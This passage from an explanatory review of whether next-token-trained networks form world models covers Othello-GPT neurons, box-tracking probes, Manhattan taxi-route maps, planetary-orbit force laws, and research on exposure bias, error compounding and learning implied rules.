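A programmer could find the legal moves in Othello with a short procedure that checks each empty square in all eight directions for a line of the opponent's discs ending in one of the player's own. Othello-GPT seems to use a much less tidy method.

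OthelloGPT's neurons are the individual units that compute new features within each layer. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how strongly each neuron responds from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. A typical one responds when a particular square is empty, the next square on a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which is one way a move to the empty square can be legal.

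To test whether the network relies on these neurons, Singh and colleagues switched off those that responded to one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell to less than 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 0.8 per cent of those where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the rules describe. But in most cases the move kept much more than 1 per cent of its probability, so the network must have other ways of predicting it.

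Similar rules help to build the network's representation of the board. An earlier analysis, which Singh and colleagues extend, found a neuron in the second layer that applies this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. This is often right, but A4 may have been legal because of a different line, and other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake. The rule also covers only one line of squares. Researchers call a large collection of such rules a "bag of heuristics".

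A network can have both a model of the board and a bag of heuristics. The board code is the form in which the network stores its intermediate result, and the heuristics are the rules it uses to compute and use that result. In Othello-GPT, the first five layers mostly work out the board, and neurons in the sixth and seventh use it to find legal moves. Editing the board code affects the rules that depend on it whether the network has one general procedure or many local ones, so a successful edit doesn't show which it has.

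The structure of a transformer also favours local rules. Someone following a game can update the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer working this way would need about one layer per move, up to 60. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to combine information about many moves at once.

The network also takes shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often has all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where it has the whole board right. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may not need every disc. Editing its internal board in the second half of games still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, however, so it continues to use the board.

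### Models trained on ordinary text

Ordinary text has no game board to compare a model's internal state with, so researchers have looked for representations of simpler things. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent space and time, and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites their work as evidence that transformers can encode geographical coordinates. A set of encoded coordinates resembles the map of the solar system on Andreas's scale. It stores facts that stay the same from one text to the next, so finding it doesn't show whether a model can follow a changing situation.

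*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested whether language models can keep track of objects in short stories where characters move them from place to place. A model was correct if it gave an object's final location a higher probability than a wrong one. Among the Pythia models, which have had no post-training, accuracy rose from 53.5 per cent for the smallest, with 70 million weights, to 89.6 per cent for the largest, with 12 billion. People who chose between locations after reading the same kind of story averaged 79.3 per cent. The models' results held up when the stories used invented words or unlikely objects, so the models weren't relying only on where such things are usually kept.

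This ability seems to come from pretraining. Drożdż and Heilbron compared OLMo 2 models before and after post-training and found that post-training made them no better at assigning probabilities to the locations of things. The smallest model's score on this measure fell from 88.5 to 78 per cent. Post-training did improve the models' answers to direct questions about where things were, by up to 52 percentage points.

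However, the experiment measured only behaviour, and a model could do well without tracking the whole scene. Finding the last sentence in which someone put the key down might be enough to work out where it ended up.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this kind of strategy inside three models without post-training: Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each text describes seven boxes and their contents, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to continue.

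If a model kept a running record of the boxes, a probe at the last word should be able to find which box each object is in. In CodeLlama, such probes gave the right box for fewer than 30 per cent of the objects mentioned. Probes that tested only whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, but they detected only 63 per cent of the objects that were in the box. The model seems to gather the information it needs about one box when the text requires it.

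A failed probe is weak evidence, as the black and white labels in Othello showed, but Tang and colleagues supported their conclusion by predicting the models' mistakes. They found that CodeLlama handles removal by marking the object as removed, without properly connecting the mark to a box. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove it from Box 0, the instruction should have no effect, but the mark would lead the model to leave the hat out of Box 3. CodeLlama made this mistake in 84 per cent of cases and the much larger Llama model in 49 per cent. When the researchers erased the mark from the activations, the models put the hat back in Box 3 in 66 and 59 per cent of these failures, respectively.

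Other mistakes became rare in the larger model. When the text removed an object and then put it in another box, CodeLlama left it out 62 per cent of the time, but Llama only 1 per cent. The belief-state experiments showed that language models can also follow a hidden state over a long sequence in some settings. The box results show that a model without post-training can often give the right answer without keeping a complete record of the situation.

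### Which kind of world model this is

Chawla and colleagues note that researchers who study the insides of networks generally use "world model" to mean a representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. This is the first of the three senses, a state representation. The evidence that Othello networks have one is very strong: they learned only from next-token prediction, the probes are accurate, and the edits work even on impossible boards. For ordinary text the evidence is patchier and often points to a partial state that the model assembles on demand.

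The evidence for a transition model is mixed. Finding the legal moves on an edited board isn't enough to show one, because a transition model must also give the board that results from a move. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT encodes which discs the latest move has flipped. When they removed a flip from this encoding, the network's predictions largely shifted to match the board without that flip, with errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained probes that distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move breaks, but they haven't yet used edits to test whether the network uses this information.

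The network has also learned the rules imperfectly. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to about 7 per cent by the end of a game, even though its most probable move is almost always legal. When Yuan and Søgaard had their models produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose from below 0.1 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on championship games can treat a move as legal after one opening but illegal after another that leads to the same board.

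None of these experiments shows an explanatory model. The rules found in Othello-GPT belong to particular squares, and the network couldn't output moves to the extra squares on a larger board. Its training games were random, so predicting them didn't require learning why one move is better than another. The shared board code in *MetaOthello* comes closest, because it doesn't depend on the names of the squares or on a single set of rules. But those networks had trained on both games, and an explanatory model would have to apply what it learned from one game to another it had never encountered.

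## Accurate predictions from an incoherent map: taxi routes and planetary orbits

Probes and edits can show that a network represents the board and uses that representation, but its predictions may still contradict each other. Researchers can also test for a world model without looking inside the network, by checking whether all its predictions could have come from one consistent world. Vafa and colleagues did this with the Manhattan taxi routes mentioned earlier, and some of the same researchers later did it with planetary orbits. In both cases, networks predicted almost perfectly but failed the test, although other researchers have since disputed what the failures prove.

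### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The experiment represents Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The network never receives a map. It trains on texts that each give an origin, a destination, the compass directions that lead from one to the other (N, NE, W and so on), and an end token.

Vafa and colleagues took the origins and destinations from records of real taxi rides, but they generated the routes themselves in three ways. The first set contains 2.9 million shortest paths. The second contains 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, which they computed after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contains 91 million random walks through the streets. They trained separate transformers on each set.

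All three models did very well by the usual measures. The next turn they predicted was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked for whole routes between pairs of points that weren't in the training data, 96 to 99 per cent of the routes used only real streets, and 97 per cent of those from the shortest-path model were as short as possible. A linear probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the last layer more than 90 per cent of the time.

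The researchers then applied two stricter tests. The first, the compression test, relies on the fact that two taxis at the same corner with the same destination can take the same onward routes, however they got there. The researchers gave a model one of two routes to the same corner and sampled 30 continuations. The model passed if, after the other route, it also gave every turn in those continuations a probability above 1 per cent. The random-walk model passed half the time, the shortest-path model 10 per cent of the time and the noisy-path model 5 per cent. When the test covered only the next turn, the random-walk model scored 100 per cent.

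The distinction test compares taxis in two situations where some continuations are legal for one taxi and illegal for the other. It measures what share of these differences the model's predictions reproduce. The random-walk model reproduced nearly all of them, the shortest-path model 20 per cent and the noisy-path model 24 per cent.

The low distinction scores partly result from the training data. Most legal turns don't lie on a shortest path, so a perfect predictor of shortest paths would give them almost no probability and would fail this test. The compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the shortest way from a corner to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the corner.

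Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. A program put the intersections in their true places and followed 6,400 generated routes, drawing real streets wherever the directions matched them. When a model gave a direction in which no street existed, the program added whichever false street made the most of the following directions possible. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. Occasional random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes, as often as the model made errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

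The map's incoherence matters in practice when the model has to handle detours. As a model generated a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its next turn with another legal one from which the destination could still be reached. Navigation software with a correct map would work out a new route. The table gives the percentage of routes that remained valid when the replacement turns were random.

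| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

When the researchers instead substituted the legal turn with the lowest predicted probability, the random-walk model's score at 75 per cent fell to 51.

The shortest-path data contain no taxi that has left the shortest path, so training never corrected the model's predictions for such a taxi. The random walks include wrong turns of every kind, and the model trained on them handles most detours. That model also had the most data and was much larger than the shortest-path model. But size can't be the main reason for its success, because the noisy-path model also had 1.5 billion weights and handled detours no better than the shortest-path model.

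The same contrast appears in Othello. Othello-GPT has two versions, one trained on random games and one on championship games, and both nearly always chose legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found that the random-game version passed the compression test 98 per cent of the time, while the championship version almost never did. When they replaced one move in ten with a random legal move, the random-game version still produced legal games 97 per cent of the time, and the championship version only 5 per cent. Championship players avoid most of the moves that the rules allow, so their games cover only a small part of what can happen on the board.

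### Losing the place on a good map

A test of outputs can't distinguish a bad map from a good map that the network uses unreliably. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk model. They averaged the network's activations for each intersection and identified the taxi's position by finding the average nearest to the current activations. This method was right at least nine times in ten for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

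They also tested whether the network used this code. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they changed its encoded position to that of another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network chose the move correct for the new position. When they used the codes of random intersections instead, it did so in only 8 per cent.

The network encodes streets too. When Beckmann and colleagues added the code for an intersection and then gave the network a move, the code for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77 per cent of streets. This is evidence of an imperfect transition model, the second sense of "world model". A separate part of the activations works like a compass pointing towards the destination. When the researchers removed it, the network still chose legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

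The network failed because its codes for different intersections overlap, since it has to encode more than 4,500 intersections in 1,600 numbers. This usually doesn't matter, because the code for the current intersection is strong enough. But that code weakens when a taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, which hardly ever happened in training. The code for a wrong intersection can then interfere, and the network chooses a turn that would be legal there but is illegal at the taxi's actual intersection. Vafa and colleagues' comparison with random errors doesn't rule out this explanation, because a network that has a good map but loses track of the taxi's position doesn't make random errors.

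Beckmann and colleagues also reinterpret the compression test. In the 94 failures they examined, the network had encoded the shared intersection correctly after both routes, and the errors arose later, in the continuations. Moving the destination further away while keeping the two routes the same reduced the score from 98 to 17 per cent. The test therefore measures how difficult the rest of the journey is, as well as whether the network treats two routes to the same intersection alike.

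When the researchers strengthened the code for the true intersection after every move, the compression score rose from 52 to 69 per cent, and the success rate with frequent adversarial detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Losing track of its location therefore accounts for some of the network's failures, but many remained after this repair. Longer training also helps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that a plain next-token model trained for six passes over the random walks, instead of one, scored 65 per cent on compression and produced valid routes 85 per cent of the time with random detours at three out of four turns.

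The defence doesn't extend to the other two models, which were trained on efficient routes and do seem to lack most of the map. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17 per cent in the noisy-path model. The original probe did better, but it measured accuracy over examples, not how many intersections the model encoded reliably. Probes trained to identify which intersection a street leads to were right less than a quarter of the time in these two models, compared with 89 per cent of the time in the random-walk model.

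### Planetary orbits

Planetary motion follows from one short law, unlike a street map, which is a long list of facts. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also accounts for tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. This tests for an explanatory model, the third sense of "world model".

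They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins, so each coordinate became one of 7,000 tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

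Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the network could use this law, the researchers fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on a new task. They gave it the orbits of the planets in our own solar system, with the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it had to predict the force at the others. Its predictions were poor.

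They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. When they applied the same procedure to a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

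This comparison could have been unfair, because a light planet follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass. Even a perfect predictor could not work out the planet's mass, or the full force on it, from its positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Within one system only the distance changes, so one known force is enough to calculate the others from Newton's law. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies similar enough in mass to noticeably affect each other's motion. It produced the formula F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which correctly makes the force weaker with distance but is still the wrong law.

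### The inductive bias probe

The force test checks for one particular law. Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is the kind of pattern a learner favours when limited data fit several. If a network has a model of the Othello board, it should generalise according to the board when it learns something new about a few games.

Suppose that openings A and B lead to one board, and openings C and D lead to another. The researchers label the first board "yes" and the second "no", fine-tune the network on some labelled openings, and test it on these four. A network that generalises from the board outputs yes, yes, no, no. If it outputs yes, no, yes, no, it does not respect state, because it gives different labels to openings that lead to the same board. If it outputs yes for all four, it respects state perfectly but does not distinguish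 state, because it gives both boards the same label. Two boards can also receive the same label by chance, so the researchers repeat the procedure with 100 sets of random labels. They then score the network on respecting state and on distinguishing it, where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

An Othello transformer trained on next-token prediction scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. The same network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made it more likely to generalise according to the board. On a simpler problem, in which a marker moves left or right along a line of five positions, prediction training raised the first score from 0.27 to 0.48 but slightly lowered the second. Networks that update a running memory after each token did better on this problem.

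The Othello networks seem to group boards partly by which moves are legal. Their outputs differed less between boards with the same legal moves than between boards with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. A next-token objective rewards predicting legal moves, so one would expect it to create roughly this bias.

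These results are consistent with the discovery of an accurate board code in Othello-GPT. A network can encode the board alongside much else, such as the order of the moves, and fine-tuning on 100 examples may draw on any of it. With more examples, the board information becomes useful. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75 to 96 per cent. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal moves had similar codes, even though the network could distinguish them. This grouping was helpful because, if the network confuses two such intersections, a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

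Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning a network to test what physics it has learned may overwrite that physics, because fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network. When they repeated the orbit experiment, they found that fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard quantities that vary along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. But a linear probe on the unchanged network recovered the inverse-square relationship between force and distance.

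This is a fair objection to the conclusion that the network contained no physics. But the force in a given system depends only on the planet's position relative to the sun, and the network receives both positions as input, so a probe can find a quantity related to force even if the network never uses force to predict the orbit. Internò and colleagues' result also doesn't remove the practical failure, because a physicist can learn a few forces without forgetting how far away the planet is.

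### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the problem to the tokens. To an untrained network, bin 3,500 is no more closely related to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. It has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to try to recover the coordinates from the original network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. A network that represents space this poorly will have difficulty computing a distance, let alone a force that depends on its square.

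Cutting space into finer bins makes the problem worse. In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map grew with the number of bins to the power 1.33 and shrank with the amount of training data to the power 1.15. By this rule, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same. But bins that are too coarse limit how precisely the network can predict.

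Liu and colleagues avoided the trade-off by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and training it to minimise the squared error of the next position. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that they worked worse than tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up in a rollout, where the network runs forward on its own outputs. Each small error becomes part of the next input, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Tokens limit this by rounding every prediction to the nearest bin. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs, and continuous coordinates then gave better predictions than tokens with every amount of data they tried.

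What this network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With the last 100, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

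Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term bends its path towards the sun, with an acceleration that depends on the planet's current position. A network that receives only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute something equivalent to the last term.

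The same formula gives a reason for caution, because it can be rearranged to express the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, and a linear probe computes weighted sums. A probe could therefore read off the force from any network that holds its two inputs and an accurate prediction in a simple form. Researchers had edited the Othello network's representation of the board to see whether its predictions changed, but Liu and colleagues did not do the same with the force. They also gave the sun the same mass in every system. In the original experiment the sun's mass varied, and two positions are not enough to reveal it.

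The Newtonian network also predicted less accurately than the Keplerian one. Error fell as more past positions were available, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. If the researchers had chosen between the networks by their predictions alone, they would have chosen the Keplerian one. The Newtonian network appeared only because they withheld earlier positions that would have improved its predictions.

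All of these networks learned to predict where a planet would be next, but predictive success didn't determine which model they formed. When positions were cut into unrelated tokens, the network formed a patchwork, with a different law of gravity for each sample. A network given continuous coordinates encoded ellipses if it had a long memory and forces if it had a short one. The format of the data and the design of the network did much to determine which model formed, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments both were chosen by people who already knew the right answer.

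A network that uses tokens can still be improved, however. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and added a second training task, outputting the planet's angular momentum, a measure of its rotation around the sun that stays constant along an orbit. This improved the network's forecasts of positions, even though the network did not use the extra output when forecasting. But this too required someone to know in advance which quantity mattered.

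### From small models to large ones

The taxi and orbit networks disprove a simple version of Sutskever's argument, that a network which predicts extremely well must have found the law behind its data. They are weaker evidence about whether a large language model has found such laws. The orbit network could use a law of gravity only to predict orbits. Ordinary text describes gravity in tides, falling apples, spacecraft and sport, and a single law that covered all of these might lower the loss more than separate patterns for each. The success of training on random walks and random games also suggests that varied data can lead to a better world model, and a large language model's training data are far more varied than a list of orbits.

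Newton's law also appears explicitly in text, so a large model doesn't have to discover it. Applying the law when nobody mentions it is a harder test. In the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave this test to three of the leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten true values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values. The models were told that the numbers concerned a planet orbiting a sun, but not that the values to fill in were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas that best matched them were not Newton's, although all three models could have stated the law if asked. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the models may have failed because they didn't guess what the numbers meant, rather than because they didn't understand gravity.

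Two other experiments found weaknesses like those of the taxi networks. Vafa and colleagues gave language models logic puzzles about which of three people sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when it was given two differently worded sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently only 21 per cent of the time. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) tested a language model trained to navigate, forcing it onto a different road at a critical point in each of 10,000 routes it had got right. The model then chose a usable road as its next step in only 12 per cent of cases.

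Results from models of 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to how models of late 2026 perform. Newer tests cover more complicated worlds. *CivWorldBench* (2026) evaluates eleven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on predicting events in simulated worlds with many agents, including the effects of interventions. It also tests whether these predictions improve an agent's decisions. But all of these models reason at length before they answer, and post-training has shaped that reasoning, so a high score would not be evidence about next-token prediction alone.

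## What is lost by predicting one step at a time, and which changes help

Two of the three taxi networks failed after detours partly because of how next-token training works. In this training, the model always receives the true text so far, a procedure called teacher forcing. A poor prediction raises the loss but doesn't change the text the model receives next. In use, the model continues from its own outputs, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains, after one error the model bases every later token on a corrupted text.

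### Compounding errors

LeCun has used this mismatch to argue that language models can't be reliable over long outputs. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the answer never gets back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1 per cent, this falls to a half after about 70 tokens and to 13 per cent after 200. Reducing e to 0.1 per cent only moves the halfway point to about 700 tokens. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

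The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no possibility of recovery. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Recovery greatly changes the result. If a model goes off track at 1 per cent of steps, but has a 20 per cent chance of recovering at each step once off track, then in the long run it is on track 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, of the time, however long the text becomes. This helps only when the task allows corrections, as writing a proof does, and not when a mistake is irreversible, as when a robot drops a glass and breaks it.

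Tokens also differ in importance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, while grammar and the nearby text largely determine the rest. If only ten tokens in a 100-token answer can make it wrong, each with a 1 per cent error rate, the whole answer is right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent if all 100 carried that risk. But nobody has yet measured all the quantities in this model of errors on a single task.

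Experiments confirm that errors aren't independent, and show that earlier errors can make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the researchers named one word, and the model added its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without written reasoning, even the best one made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then inserted errors into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token training causes this, because the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

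Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. This shows that a system can produce one token at a time without its errors growing as LeCun's formula predicts. But the ability comes largely from post-training, so it doesn't vindicate next-token prediction alone.

Predicting one token at a time does not in itself cause errors. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A perfect next-token predictor that generates text by continuing from its own outputs would therefore produce every possible text as often as the source does.

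### Uncertainty that no model can remove

Some of the error in a rollout isn't a fault at all. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, studied a quantity that changes by the rule

x′ = 0.9x + noise

In one time series, each new value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random number with mean zero and variance 1. A model fitted to predict one step ahead learned the coefficient almost exactly, as 0.9001. Its average squared error was 0.998 at one step and 5.10 at sixteen steps, when it ran forward on its own outputs.

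This growth comes from random numbers drawn after the model makes its forecast. Two of them contribute to the error of a two-step forecast, the later one in full and the earlier one multiplied by 0.9, so the expected squared error is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. For sixteen steps, it is about 5.08. A model given the true coefficient did no better than the fitted model, and neither did a model trained on eight-step rollouts.

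A good model must represent this uncertainty. If it only multiplies by 0.9 at each step, it produces a single line that sinks towards zero and doesn't show that the real value may end up far from it. If it also adds a new random number at each step, repeated rollouts produce a range of futures with the right spread. Language models do something similar when they pick each token at random according to its probability.

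For other rules, repeating the average prediction doesn't even give the right average. Suppose a sequence starts at 0 and each new value is the square of the previous one plus the same kind of noise. The average prediction for the first step is 0, and applying the rule to that gives 0 again. But the true average after two steps is 1, because the second step squares the first random number, and that square averages 1.

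Under teacher forcing, the model receives the true value before each prediction, so its error at the sixteenth step is still 0.998. A training curve therefore doesn't show how far a rollout will stray.

Wang and colleagues also describe an error that a better model can avoid. A point moves around a circle by the same angle at each step, apart from slight noise, and the network receives only its horizontal position. That position is the same on the way up as on the way down, so one observation isn't enough to tell where the point will go next. A network that received only the latest observation had an eight-step error of 2.268, while one that received the last eight observations had an error of 0.030. At sixteen steps the errors were 0.778 and 0.056. That gap is unusually small because a full turn takes just under sixteen steps, so the point is almost back where it started.

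Both networks had trained on one-step predictions. Training the second on eight-step rollouts instead reduced its sixteen-step error only from 0.056 to 0.053. The first network did badly because its input didn't determine the state, and training on longer rollouts couldn't supply the missing information. A language model's input usually includes a lot of earlier text, so it is more likely to contain the information the model needs, though the model may still fail to learn how to use it.

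### A shortcut that teacher forcing allows

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argued that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning an accurate next-token predictor. LeCun's formula assumes that each step is nearly right and describes what happens over many steps, but in Bachmann and Nagarajan's example the model goes wrong at the first step.

On an imaginary map, five roads leave a central town, and each passes through several other towns without branching before it ends. The model receives a shuffled list of the links between neighbouring towns, plus the start and the destination, and must list the towns along the road that connects them. The easy method is to trace the road back from the destination.

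Under teacher forcing, the model can predict almost every town without doing this, because it is given the correct previous town and only needs to find the link that leads out of it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn to plan only from predicting the first town after the start. That prediction requires several backward steps in a row, and one wrong step usually makes the result no better than a guess, so the training signal does little to help the model learn the steps.

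The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, another type of network, on 200,000 such maps until the networks fitted the training data perfectly. On new maps with five roads, the networks chose the right one about a fifth of the time, no better than guessing. When they were given a wrong first town, the networks nearly always followed that road to its end. The networks had never learned to plan a route, so checking their output for errors couldn't have recovered a plan.

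Two changes supported this diagnosis. Networks trained to list the towns in reverse order did much better, because each town then follows from the one before it. The researchers also removed the true answer from the input, so the network had to predict the whole road from the map. This worked on some of the easier maps, but usually the network couldn't fit even the training data.

The result is narrower than it first appeared. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that small changes, such as masking some of the answer tokens in the input, make the task learnable under ordinary teacher forcing, though larger maps remain difficult. In an *FAQ* about the original experiment, Nagarajan accepts that language branches in a way these roads do not, that training on roads of mixed lengths should solve the problem, and that reinforcement learning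 or written reasoning could help. Nagarajan still worries that next-token training may waste some of what could be learned from the data. Even so, the experiment exposes a gap in the argument from perfect prediction, because a network can fit its training text perfectly and have enough capacity for the right method without learning it.

### Learning what the facts imply

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) tests whether a network that learns individual facts also learns the rules connecting them. For example, if going left from state 1 leads to state 2, and right undoes left, then going right from state 2 must lead back to state 1. A network that infers this has learned more than a list of transitions and is closer to having an explanatory model.

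They built artificial worlds with 1,024 numbered states and actions that led from one state to another. The actions were random except that they obeyed a rule. In some worlds, one action undid another. In others, the order of two actions made no difference, or one action had the same effect as two others in succession, just as "grandparent" means "parent's parent". The networks trained on 95 per cent of the transitions, which together with the rule determined the remaining 5 per cent.

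The researchers compared two ways of training a network on the same short paths. In next-state training, the network received a starting state, an action, the resulting state and another action, and predicted each new state in turn. In compositional training, it also predicted every state, but its input left out the intermediate one, so it had to work out the final state from the starting state and the two actions.

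Networks trained to predict the next state fitted all the transitions they had seen but did no better than chance on unseen ones. This held for every type of network tested and all three kinds of rule. In the world where the action "right" undoes "left", neither a network 17 times larger nor longer training helped. In 64 per cent of their wrong answers, the next-state networks gave the result of a different action from the same state, as though the two actions were interchangeable, which the training data contradicted almost everywhere.

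When the intermediate states were hidden, average accuracy on the unseen transitions was 96 per cent. The networks learned the rules long after they had learned the training transitions. In the left-and-right world, a transformer got every training transition right after 1,200 steps but needed 16,000 to get half of the unseen ones right.

The same pattern appeared in simulated rooms, where the network had to predict what a camera would see after moving. Unless the camera hits furniture, moving left undoes moving right, and going forward and then right leads to the same place as going right and then forward. Networks that received the intermediate views got 50 per cent of the unseen results right for the first rule and 51 per cent for the second. Networks that didn't receive them scored 83 and 93 per cent. Shifting the pixels of the current view scored 41 and 44 per cent.

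Detkov and Thomson took family and succession records from the database Wikidata, renamed the people, and fine-tuned existing language models on sentences about them. One set of sentences named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". Another left that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". They then tested the models on facts that the sentences implied but never stated in that form, such as who Dana's grandparent is. Models trained on sentences that named the middle person averaged 1 per cent, while those trained on sentences that left the person out scored 73 per cent on grandparents and 45 per cent on predecessors and successors.

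The grandparent score should be treated with some caution, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" nearly states the answer. Removing such hints from an artificial world lowered accuracy from 92 to 50 per cent, but next-state training scored zero with or without the hints.

Hiding the intermediate states didn't always work. No network learned that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start, even when the training paths were long enough to include the whole loop. The language models also failed to infer from "Ines is Dana's parent" that Dana is Ines's child. Parents can have several children, and in artificial family trees even a 10 per cent chance of a second child cut accuracy from 99 to 63 per cent.

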